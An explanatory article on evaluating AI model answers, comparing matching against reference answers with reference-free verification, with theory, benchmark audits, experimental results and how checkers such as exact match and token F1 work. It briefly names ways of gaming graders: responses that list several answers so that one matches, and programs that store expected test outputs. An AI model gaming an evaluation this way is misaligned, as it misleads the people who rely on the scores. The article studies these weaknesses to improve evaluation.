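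The same construction works with several variables. Multiplying the sine terms by large enough polynomials gives an expression f that stays above 1 everywhere if the original equation has no whole-number solution, and reaches 0 if it has one. The expression |1 − f| + 1 − f is 0 everywhere in the first case and positive somewhere in the second. Anyone who could always tell whether this expression equals the reference answer "0" could therefore decide whether any such equation has a whole-number solution. Richardson's version needs only one variable.

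Few exam answers encode a problem like this. Chandak and colleagues observe that symbolic rules are often enough for comparing mathematical answers. This is consistent with Richardson's theorem, which rules out only a method that works for every expression.

A similar construction for programs uses the halting problem. Suppose the task is to write a program that takes a whole number n and prints 0, and the reference is a single line that does so. A candidate could run another program, X, for n steps, then print 1 if X has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. The candidate is equivalent to the reference exactly when X never stops, so no algorithm can decide equivalence in every case. Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what a program computes, except those that all programs have or all lack. *AI and Intro Theory* (Fortnow, 2025) applies the theorem to programs in general. Removing the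 reference wouldn't help, since deciding whether the candidate always prints 0 is the same problem.

### Graph isomorphism

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. Chandak and colleagues use graphs to show that matching can be harder than verification, and state twice that graph isomorphism is NP-hard. The problem is in NP, because a proposed relabelling can be checked in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that it is NP-hard or found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. The related problem of deciding whether one graph contains a copy of another is NP-complete, which may explain the mistake.

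László Babai announced a much faster algorithm for graph isomorphism in November 2015. The computer scientist Joshua Grochow told Quanta Magazine (2015) that perhaps nobody but Babai had expected such a result within ten years. Harald Helfgott found an error in the proof in January 2017, and Babai repaired it within days. The algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time, meaning it takes at most n raised to some fixed power of log n steps. This bound grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. The proof is hard to follow even for specialists. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) names two theorems that he gave up on fully understanding, then writes "Don't even get me started" about Babai's proof.

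If graph isomorphism were NP-hard, Babai's algorithm would solve 3-SAT in quasipolynomial time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a reason to think this impossible until it was refuted in October 2026. There is still an older argument against NP-hardness. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed in 1987 that if graph isomorphism were NP-complete, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Fortnow's list of OpenAI's results includes one on Weisfeiler-Leman refinement, a technique for telling graphs apart, but none of the listed titles mentions a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism or a proof that it is NP-hard.

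Chandak and colleagues are still right that a graph can be easier to check directly than to match against a reference. Their example question asks for a graph with a cycle, a path that returns to its starting point. A checker can repeatedly delete any point with fewer than two lines. If any points are left at the end, the graph has a cycle. This takes polynomial time and needs no reference.

Matching against a reference graph is also the wrong test when the question asks for any graph with a cycle. If the reference is a triangle and the candidate is a square, the candidate is correct because it has a cycle. The matcher rejects it because the two graphs are not isomorphic, and a faster isomorphism algorithm would not change that.

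Isomorphism is the right test when all the correct graphs are relabellings of one another. The answer to a chemistry question might be the structure of isobutane, in which one carbon atom is joined to three others. Ordinary butane has the same atoms, but its carbons form a chain, so counting atoms isn't enough to tell the two apart. Eugene Luks proved in the early 1980s that isomorphism can be tested in polynomial time when no point has more than a fixed number of lines. Since atoms form only a few bonds each, matching molecules is easy in theory as well as in practice.

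### Answers in ordinary language

When answers are in ordinary language, the difficulty is usually deciding what should count as agreement. "Which of these was a cause of the First World War?" has one right answer if only one of the four options was a cause, but the same question asked without options has many. If the key contains only "the alliance system", a matcher would wrongly reject "the assassination of Franz Ferdinand".

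Chandak and colleagues removed the options from two multiple-choice tests: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They kept only questions that were specific and had a unique answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. This filter removed more than half the data, and the remaining questions were weighted more heavily towards science and mathematics. Anyone converting a test in history or law should therefore expect to rewrite many questions or list several reference answers for each.

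The amount of detail an answer needs also depends on the question. *Tomayto, Tomahto* has a question about what is typical of Southern California's weather besides many sunny days. The reference is "infrequent rain", and the candidate "rain" omits the essential word "infrequent". But for a question about which types of teachers are retiring most, "secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers", because the question already mentions teachers. The acceptable error in a number also depends on the question. Allowing an error of one unit is reasonable for the height of Everest in metres, but would wrongly accept 1423 as the year of the Treaty of Melno, which was signed in 1422.

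Sometimes comparing two answers requires the source passage as well as the question. In another example from Bulian and colleagues, the question is who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world of the future. The reference is "women" and the candidate is "Queen Bees". The two match only because the passage uses "Queen Bees" as a metaphor for women, so a matcher without the passage has no good basis for accepting the candidate.

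In that study, when a candidate answer wasn't identical to the reference, raters judged it equivalent 55% of the time. Two people rating the same pair agreed 92% of the time, so no program could have agreed with both of them on the other 8%.

Long answers cause a more serious problem, because the definition of equivalence allows a candidate to add relevant information but not misleading information. For a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency in humans, the reference was "HIV/AIDS", and raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". The reference doesn't show whether the second half is true, so a rater has to know some medicine or look it up, which is reference-free verification.

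The reduction at the start has a more natural version, in which the candidate answer is "yes, and P", where P is a relevant claim, instead of "yes if P, otherwise no". If false additions count against an answer, the matcher must determine whether P is true. A matcher that ignores everything beyond the reference avoids this, but it will accept a correct sentence followed by nine false ones.

### Answers that change

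A recorded answer can also become wrong later. The chromatic number of the plane is the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of a flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. According to Gasarch, the best known lower bound was 4 for nearly 70 years, until Aubrey de Grey raised it to 5 in 2018, and OpenAI published a proof in 2026 that raised it to 6.

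An answer key from 2020 would list 5 as the answer to "What is the best known lower bound on the chromatic number of the plane?" Comparing 6 with 5 is still easy, but the matcher now rejects 6, the correct answer, and accepts 5 from a model whose training data ended before the bound improved.

Adding "as of January 2020" to the question keeps the correct answer at 5 permanently. For a question like "Who is the prime minister?", the test makers can either add a date or keep updating the answer key. An answer without a date also makes matching ambiguous, since "5" may be correct for 2020 but wrong for today.

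### How often the key is wrong

In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) checked the reference answers to 100 questions by hand. A program had generated the questions from Wikipedia categories. The reference answer to one of them, "action comedy films from Taiwan or comedy films about martial arts from China", lists three films. Other questions in the original collection have up to 20 correct answers.

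For each question, Scales and colleagues collected the existing reference answers and every answer the tested systems had proposed. They checked the evidence in Wikipedia and elsewhere on the web, then classified each answer as a match, not a match or debatable. They left the debatable answers out of the scoring. Some reference answers lacked adequate support, and some correct answers were missing from the reference set.

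The researchers who revised the answer key concluded that at least a third of the apparent errors in earlier experiments were cases where the key was wrong or debatable. In the earlier study, a system that retrieved relevant documents found every reference answer for 35% of the questions. With the revised key, their version of that system did so for 55%. Part of the increase may come from changes to the system, since they also merged passages from the same Wikipedia page. The revised key may still lack some correct answers, because they would not have checked an answer that was in neither the old key nor any system's output.

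A small share of wrong references can cause a large share of a model's apparent errors. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 questions, and a model answers 90% of both the affected and the unaffected questions correctly. A matcher then rejects 45 correct answers, along with at most 100 real mistakes. Nearly a third of the apparent errors come from the key, although only 5% of the references are wrong. This share grows as the model improves.

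Audits of better-known benchmarks have found very different error rates, partly because they count different things as errors. Aryo Gema and colleagues re-examined 5,700 questions from MMLU, the widely used multiple-choice test from which MMLU-Pro was developed. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, counting unclear questions and questions with several correct options as well as wrong answer keys. In virology, 57% of the questions they examined had an error.

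In 2025 researchers at MIT rechecked GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They looked at the 219 problems on which at least one of several leading models had disagreed with the answer key. They corrected the answers to 10 (0.8% of the test) and removed 110 (8.3%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, so fixing the questions mattered much more than correcting the key. The method can't find a wrong answer in the key that every model also gave.

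The rate was much higher for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that experts wrote to be difficult for AI. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, estimated in July 2025 that published research directly conflicts with the reference answers to 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. The test's makers later found expert disagreement on about 18% of such questions. One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, which lasted for milliseconds, and that it is probably neither a gas nor chemically inert. Difficult questions are especially likely to have wrong reference answers because few people can check them.

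### Using a rubric or a direct test

Chandak and colleagues say matching doesn't suit translation, summarisation, theorem proving or coding, and suggest rubrics or running the code instead. A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. If the question is whether two medicines are safe to take together, the rubric might give five points for mentioning a risk of bleeding and two for advising the person to see a pharmacist, and subtract five for an unsafe dose. Many different replies can earn full marks, so there is no need to list them all.

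HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses this method to mark replies to 5,000 conversations about health, with criteria that 262 doctors wrote. A criterion such as "mentions a risk of bleeding" works like a small reference answer, since the marker only has to find that statement in the reply, but one such as "everything in the reply is accurate" still requires the marker to verify every claim. Rubrics are therefore most useful when experts can state in advance what a good answer must include and which mistakes matter.

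A direct test is better when a program can check the property that makes an answer correct. The program can look for a cycle in a graph, for example, or run submitted code on sample inputs. Direct tests also work for questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* is a collection of unsolved mathematical problems, each with its own program for checking proposed solutions. One example in its *FrontierMath* concerns book graphs, which consist of triangles that share an edge. However, Epoch AI describes the checking programs as labour-intensive to write.

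Tests of a program can miss errors because they cover only the inputs tried. If the candidate that secretly runs X prints its first 1 at n = 1,000,000, it passes every test with a smaller n. A program that stores the expected outputs for 20 test inputs also passes all 20. Keeping the inputs secret prevents this, but a program that computes its outputs can still fail on an input that nobody thought to include.

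## What experiments show about grading with and without a reference

Perfect solvers and matchers exist only in theory, so we need experiments to measure how much a reference answer helps an actual language model. Typically, a model grades answers that people or a reliable program have already marked, and the researchers measure how well the two sets of marks agree. Many papers call the model a "judge" whether or not it sees a reference. Below, a "matcher" is a model that sees the reference answer and a "verifier" is one that doesn't.

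### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw agreement can make a useless grader look good. If 70% of the answers are correct, a grader that accepts every answer agrees with the true marks 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a grader that marks 60% of the answers correctly and tosses a coin for the rest agrees 80% of the time.

They therefore use Scott's π, which measures how far the agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

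π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If one grader accepts a share p of the answers and the other accepts a share q, their average is m = (p + q)/2, and P_e = m² + (1 − m)². The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything worse.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and a grader accepts 65 of those and 5 of the 30 wrong ones. It agrees with the true marks on 90 answers. Each set of marks has 70% of the answers correct, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and π is (0.9 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.76. For a grader that accepts everything, the mean share marked correct, m, is 0.85, P_e is 0.745 and π is about −0.18. If half the answers are correct, a grader that can mark 60% of them and tosses a coin for the rest agrees with the true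 marks on 80%. Its π is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6, which equals the share of answers it can mark.

Some studies instead use Cohen's κ, which computes chance agreement from each grader's acceptance rate separately. κ equals π when both graders accept the same share of answers. Otherwise κ is higher, so it penalizes graders less for accepting too many or too few answers.

### Matching on mathematics problems

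Chandak and colleagues first had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, answer the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems with short final answers. A rule-based program marked the answers by comparing them with the reference answers. They then measured how well other grading methods agreed with those marks. DeepSeek v3 is a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

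| Method | What the grader or test-taker sees | Scott's π |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 as matcher | question, answer and reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as matcher | question, answer and reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as verifier | question and answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judging each option separately | question and one option at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | question and all the options | 0.26 |
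| Choosing the option the model finds most probable as a continuation | question, then each option | 0.07 |

About half of the answers were correct, so a π of 0.72 means roughly 14 grading errors per hundred answers, and 0.97 means one or two. The two DeepSeek results give the best estimate of how much the reference helps, because they differ only in whether the model had it. The result for the 1.7-billion-parameter matcher shows that a grader with the reference needs little mathematical ability.

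However, the true marks also come from comparison with the references. If a reference were wrong, the matcher and the rule-based program would probably make the same mistake, and a verifier that graded the answer correctly would be scored as wrong. The experiment therefore measures how well each method reproduces marks based on the references.

Marking a multiple-choice test involves no judgement, so its low π has a different explanation: the test measures something other than the ability to produce an answer. In 85% of the disagreements, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right option for a problem it had failed to solve without options. Judging the options one at a time gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but a π of only 0.43, because it was often wrong about which problems the model could solve.

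Chandak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, to measure how much the options alone reveal about the answer. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. On a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question, it scored 83%. In one MMLU-Pro question about a change in entropy, the correct option stands out because it is "0" with no unit, while the other nine are in joules per kelvin.

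### Answers in ordinary language

A rule-based program can grade most MATH answers, so a language model isn't really needed there. Many answers in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond are in words, and Chandak and colleagues needed human graders for these.

DeepSeek v3 rated about 5,500 of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions as answerable without their options. The researchers drew 800 of these, balanced by subject, and gave a different 200 to each of GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. Each model also answered all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, giving 792 more answers. Two of the researchers graded the answers independently, using web searches and calculators and allowing numerical errors of up to 1%. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question, which had four answers to grade. The final comparison used only the questions with a unique answer,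 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

The larger matchers, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Small Qwen3 matchers came close. Verifiers agreed less with the human grader, even when they were much more powerful models, and multiple choice agreed less still. More than 80% of the errors that DeepSeek v3 and o4-mini made as verifiers came from accepting wrong answers. The researchers suggest that verifiers often accept an answer that looks right without working through it.

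The human graders also relied on the reference, because nobody is an expert in every subject these tests cover. Matchers therefore had the same information as the human graders, and verifiers had less. The comparison is a fair test of which method best replaces a human who has an answer key, but it doesn't compare either method with a specialist who can judge an answer without one.

Having a reference makes grading easier, but matching an answer to it still requires a reasonably good model. Llama 2 7B Chat, released in July 2023, agreed with the human marks only about as well as multiple choice did. Chandak and colleagues conclude that only more recent models match answers reliably.

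### Rankings, costs and the unique-answer limit

Replacing multiple choice with matching changed the order of the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues ranked. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, to about 60% at best, so a test that had looked nearly solved could still measure progress. Using DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B as the matcher produced no statistically significant differences in ranking, and the researchers saw no sign that these matchers favoured their own answers.

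Answer matching cost no more than multiple-choice evaluation, even with DeepSeek v3 as the matcher, and could cost less with Llama 4 Scout. Most of the cost comes from generating the answers, and models write more when they are given options. They usually solve the problem first, and if their result isn't listed, they try again or examine the options one by one. On the entropy question, Gemma-3 27B calculated 2.88 joules per kelvin, didn't find it among the options, and chose 3.2 as the closest.

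These results apply only to questions with a unique answer. They also don't cover responses designed to fool the matcher, for instance by giving several answers so that one might match.

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading 624 answers against references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the key lacked an acceptable answer. Verifiers mostly make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. The study also examined 26 answers that its annotators found correct but an existing dataset had marked wrong. Graders with only the references gave these answers a mean score of about 0.3, while graders with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. The paper recommends trusting a match and looking for independent evidence when the references don't settle whether an answer is correct.

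References help less when a task has no fixed answer. According to *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), earlier attempts to give graders a sample answer for such tasks brought only modest improvements, because the instructions barely explained how to use it. Under one of the paper's own prompts, the grader chooses whichever of two answers is closer to the sample in meaning and style.

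### When the grader can't answer the question

A reference should matter most when the grader doesn't know the answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this by recording which questions each grader could answer on its own.

Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older test, MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for those 40, and the researchers rewrote 15 that were wrong or rested on invalid reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions. Each of the 1,200 answers received three human marks, which served as the standard except for the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the answers.

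The table shows each grader's agreement with the human marks, measured by Cohen's κ. The columns separate questions the grader had answered correctly from those it got wrong.

| Grader | No reference, could answer | No reference, couldn't answer | Human reference, could answer | Human reference, couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
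| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

The graders did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer, but when given a reference, they graded those questions about as well as questions they could answer, and sometimes better. Qwen 2.5 7B with references agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without them, which supports Chandak and colleagues' finding that a small matcher can beat a large verifier. Most of this advantage comes from questions GPT-4o couldn't answer. On the questions it could answer, the difference between 0.54 and 0.46 is within the margin of error.

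A grader can't solve the problem by writing its own reference. In a version of the test where GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair, using its own answer as the reference gave a κ of 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly but only 0.16 on those it got wrong, where it did better with no reference (0.30). A mistake in its own answer can lead it to prefer another answer with the same mistake.

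Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five graders, κ was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed. It was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference taken from an unrelated question, and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Whether the reference was correct mattered much more than whether a person had written it. Graders that faithfully matched answers to a wrong reference would also produce a low κ.

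### Graders that disregard the reference

Krumdick and colleagues found cases in which a model detected that the reference was wrong and marked a correct answer as correct despite it. This helps when the model is right about the reference, but it also means that the model is partly verifying the answer itself when its task is to match the answer to the reference.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured how often this happens. They took questions from four factual datasets and replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or Joyce John II, a name drawn at random from the dataset's other answers. They then generated two candidate answers for each question, one agreeing with the original reference and one with the replacement. A grader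 should accept the candidate that agrees with the reference it is given and reject the other, so a grader that rejects everything scores 50%.

The largest losses were on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows accuracy with the original reference, then with the replacement.

| Grader | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
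| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B with extended reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The most common failure was rejecting a candidate that agreed with the replacement reference. Llama scored 36.2%, which is lower than it would have scored by rejecting every candidate, so it must also have accepted some that contradicted the replacement reference, presumably because they were true.

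When the replacement was an answer the grader believed, accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the graders understood the instructions but prioritized their own beliefs. The effect was stronger when the replacement was a famous person and weaker for facts that change quickly, which a model is likely to be less certain about.

Larger models were not consistently better. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to follow the reference reduced its loss on SciQ with random replacements from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Reasoning usually helped when the replacements were plausible. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset, so Lee and colleagues overstate the weakness when they describe it as common to all the graders they tested.

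Real answer keys seldom name a random person as the best goalkeeper, and it is reasonable to distrust one that does. The plausible replacements are more realistic, and GPT-4o still lost between 8 and 22 points with them. The most harmful case in practice would be a correct reference that contradicts the wrong answer the grader would give on its own, because the grader may then reject correct answers on the questions where the key would help most.

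### Whether checking is easier when no answer is known

Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that a verifier has to be able to answer the question itself. Other experiments give conflicting results on this, partly because they score verification differently.

Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro and MATH. The models' scores for verifying answers were close to their scores for generating them, and the smaller models were worse at verifying. But a model saw one option at a time, and got credit for verification only if it accepted the correct one and rejected all the others. If a question has ten options and each verdict has an independent 95% chance of being right, the model gets all ten right only 60% of the time. So a model could be very good at checking single answers and still score no higher on verification than on generation.

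In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied proofs, using 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it was unjustified or depended on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct. Each model then checked its own solutions, and on nearly every problem it judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly.

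This comparison favours verification, because a verifier that accepts every step marks the same share of steps correctly as the model wrote correctly. Let s be the share of steps that are correct, a the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong steps that it rejects. The verifier marks sa + (1 − s)b of the steps correctly, which is more than s whenever (1 − s)b > s(1 − a), that is, whenever it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones.

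Llama 3.3 70B's published scores on the full set imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. It therefore judged about 61% of all steps correctly, only slightly more than the 58% it would have scored by accepting every step. It was one of the models that did little better than chance on finance questions they couldn't answer.

GPT-5 was a much better verifier. Its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps averaged 87%, compared with the 50% it would have scored by accepting every step. Across the 23 general-purpose models tested, better problem-solvers tended to be better verifiers, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking such problems may require some ability to solve them. Letting a model think for longer improved its checking, but taking a majority vote among many quick attempts did not.

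*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested factual recall using 150 invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease. Eight open models were trained on ten paraphrases of each fact. At each full pass through the training sentences, the researchers tested whether a model could state the fact, confirm a correct version and reject a false one. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed quickly, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

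They also replaced some answers with new ones. The models soon gave only the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. The training data contained statements that the new answer was true, but none that the old one had become false. A model grading without a reference may therefore keep accepting an outdated answer long after it stops giving that answer itself.

Commercial models showed similar patterns. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. It confirmed a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent, it accepts only Alice's score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

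These percentages also need a correction for guessing, since a random guess gives the right verdict half the time but almost never the right basketball score. The average of 80% and 88% is 84%, which becomes 0.68 when rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. This is still higher than the 0.50 for generation.

| Experiment | What the model checks | What earns credit | Score for accepting everything |
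|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | every option for a question, one at a time | getting every verdict right | 0 |
| Pandit and colleagues, self-checking | each step of its own proof | each correct verdict | the share of steps it wrote correctly |
| Davidson and colleagues | one true and one false version of a fact | the average of the two | 50% |

The experiments also involve different kinds of difficulty. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps between verification and generation from computational and aesthetic ones. With facts, a model may remember too little to produce a score but enough to recognise it. With a proof, the steps are on the page, and checking whether one follows from another can take less work than thinking of it. An answer to a finance question may also show its working, but a verifier that misunderstands an accounting rule will probably accept working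 that misapplies it. (Davidson and colleagues also write that producing a solution is "provably harder" than checking one for many problems, but for problems in NP that would require a proof that P ≠ NP.)

These findings are compatible. A model can recognise some facts it can't recall and spot some errors in proofs it couldn't have written, yet still be unreliable on questions it doesn't understand. None of the experiments shows that verification is easier in general.

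### A bound on false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove an inequality that links the two abilities. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Let err be the probability that a model's output is in E. The inequality is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv is the error rate on a classification task called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test statements come from the model's training text, and the other half are false statements drawn uniformly at random from E. The model itself is the classifier, and it accepts a statement if its probability of producing that statement is above 1/|E|. If A is the set of accepted statements, δ is the difference between the probability that the model produces a statement in A and the share of the training text that is in A. The inequality assumes that the training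 text contains no false statements.

A short proof compares the two kinds of classification error with what the model produces.

1. Since half the test statements are valid and half are false, 2 × err_iiv is the share of the training text outside A plus the share of E inside A.
2. The model produces each false statement inside A with probability above 1/|E|. The share of E inside A is therefore no greater than the probability that the model produces one of those statements.
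3. By the definition of δ, the share of the training text outside A is at most δ plus the probability that the model produces something outside A.
4. Anything it produces outside A is either false or valid. There are at most |V| valid statements there, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E|.
5. The false statements inside and outside A add up to err. So 2 × err_iiv is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the inequality.

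For birthdays, each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and δ is 0.02, at least 0.40 − 0.003 − 0.02, or about 38%, of the model's birthday statements are false. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, but its outputs are so unlike the training text that δ is close to 1, and the inequality gives no useful lower bound on its error rate.

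Kalai and colleagues conclude that generating valid statements is harder than classifying them. This is true in the sense that a well-calibrated model that rarely states falsehoods must also be a good classifier, provided that false statements greatly outnumber valid ones. But their bound doesn't guarantee that a model that often states falsehoods can recognise them, and it doesn't concern computing time. For true-or-false questions, the numbers of valid and false statements, |V| and |E|, are equal, so subtracting |V|/|E| lowers the bound by 1 and leaves it almost uninformative.

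Unlike the classifier, which uses the model's internal probabilities, a verifier in practice is usually a model that reads a question and a candidate answer and writes a verdict. Random false statements are also probably easier to reject than a capable model's mistakes, which tend to be the false statements that seem most likely to be true.

### Questions that nobody has answered

If nobody knows the answer to a question, there is no reference to match against, so the π of 0.97 on MATH is not evidence that people or models could supervise answers to such questions. The relevant results are those for verifiers, which are much weaker and depend heavily on whether the verifier could have answered the question itself.

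One proposed remedy is to have a model grade everything and use a small number of expert marks to correct its biases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the grader is no more accurate than the model it is grading, no such correction can reduce the number of expert marks needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 expert marks would still need at least 500, and experts can't supply them for questions they can't answer or check.

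Experiments on verifiers have a related limitation, because researchers can score a verifier only if they can reliably mark the answers themselves. The mathematicians who marked the proofs for Pandit and colleagues had the official solutions. Applying the results to unsolved problems assumes that mistakes there are no harder to detect. The same study gives some reason to doubt this, since all three models caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at solving the problems, more easily than errors by the other two.

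## How automatic answer checkers work

Most automatic checkers use one of five methods, or a combination of them. The table lists the methods roughly in order of cost.

| Method | What goes in | How it decides | What comes out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | candidate and references | tidies the strings and compares them | yes or no | rejects a correct answer in different words |
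| Token F1 | candidate and references | counts shared words | a score from 0 to 1 | gives a high score to a wrong answer that contains the right words |
| Symbolic comparison | candidate and reference | converts both to mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal | yes or no | can't read the answer |
| Small trained classifier | both answers and usually the question | applies patterns learned from marked examples | a score from 0 to 1 | fails on kinds of answer that its training examples lacked |
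| Language model | question, reference, full response and instructions | reads everything and writes a verdict | a label, sometimes with reasons | accepts wrong answers or overrides the reference |

### Exact match

An exact-match checker accepts a candidate only if it is the same string as one of the reference answers. It usually tidies both strings first, a step called normalisation. The standard script for SQuAD, a reading test in which every answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia passage, lowercases the text, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces. This turns "The Eiffel Tower." into "eiffel tower".

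If the answer key is right, exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer. The exceptions come from normalisation. Deleting punctuation turns 3.5 into 35, and deleting "a" turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin".

Exact match is much less reliable when it rejects an answer than when it accepts one. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) marked 1,688 answers that the model Flan-T5 XL gave to questions from ROPES, a test of applying a background passage to a new situation. Exact match rejected 102 answers that the researchers judged correct. It treated "12 PM" as different from "12 noon", and "Mount Everest" as different from "Mt. Everest". Adding more reference answers helps, but each addition takes human time and catches fewer additional correct answers than the last.

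Language models write paragraphs, so the checker has to find the answer before it can compare it with the known one. The usual solution is to tell the model to finish with a phrase such as "Final answer:" and extract whatever follows with a regular expression (a search pattern for text). *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) tested this with 36 models. On mathematics problems, the pattern failed to extract an answer from more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's outputs and about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. A checker normally marks an answer wrong if it can't find it, even if the answer is correct.

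### Token F1

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The checker splits each answer into tokens, which here are simply words, and counts the tokens that the two answers have in common. Precision is this count divided by the number of tokens in the candidate, and recall is the count divided by the number in the reference. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

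In an example from Li and colleagues, the candidate is "WHO global leader" and the reference is "World Health Organization global public health leader". The answers share "global" and "leader", so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/7 and F1 is 0.4. The score is low partly because the checker counts "World", "Health" and "Organization" as missing, even though "WHO" stands for them.

F1 can also be high for a wrong answer. In an example from Bulian and colleagues, the question is how NP and co-NP are commonly believed to be related. The reference answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the candidate is "P is not equal to NP". Each answer has six tokens and they share five, so F1 is 5/6, or about 0.83 (the paper prints 0.84), although the candidate states a different conjecture. Because F1 ignores word order, "Germany invaded Poland" and "Poland invaded Germany" get a perfect score of 1 against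 each other.

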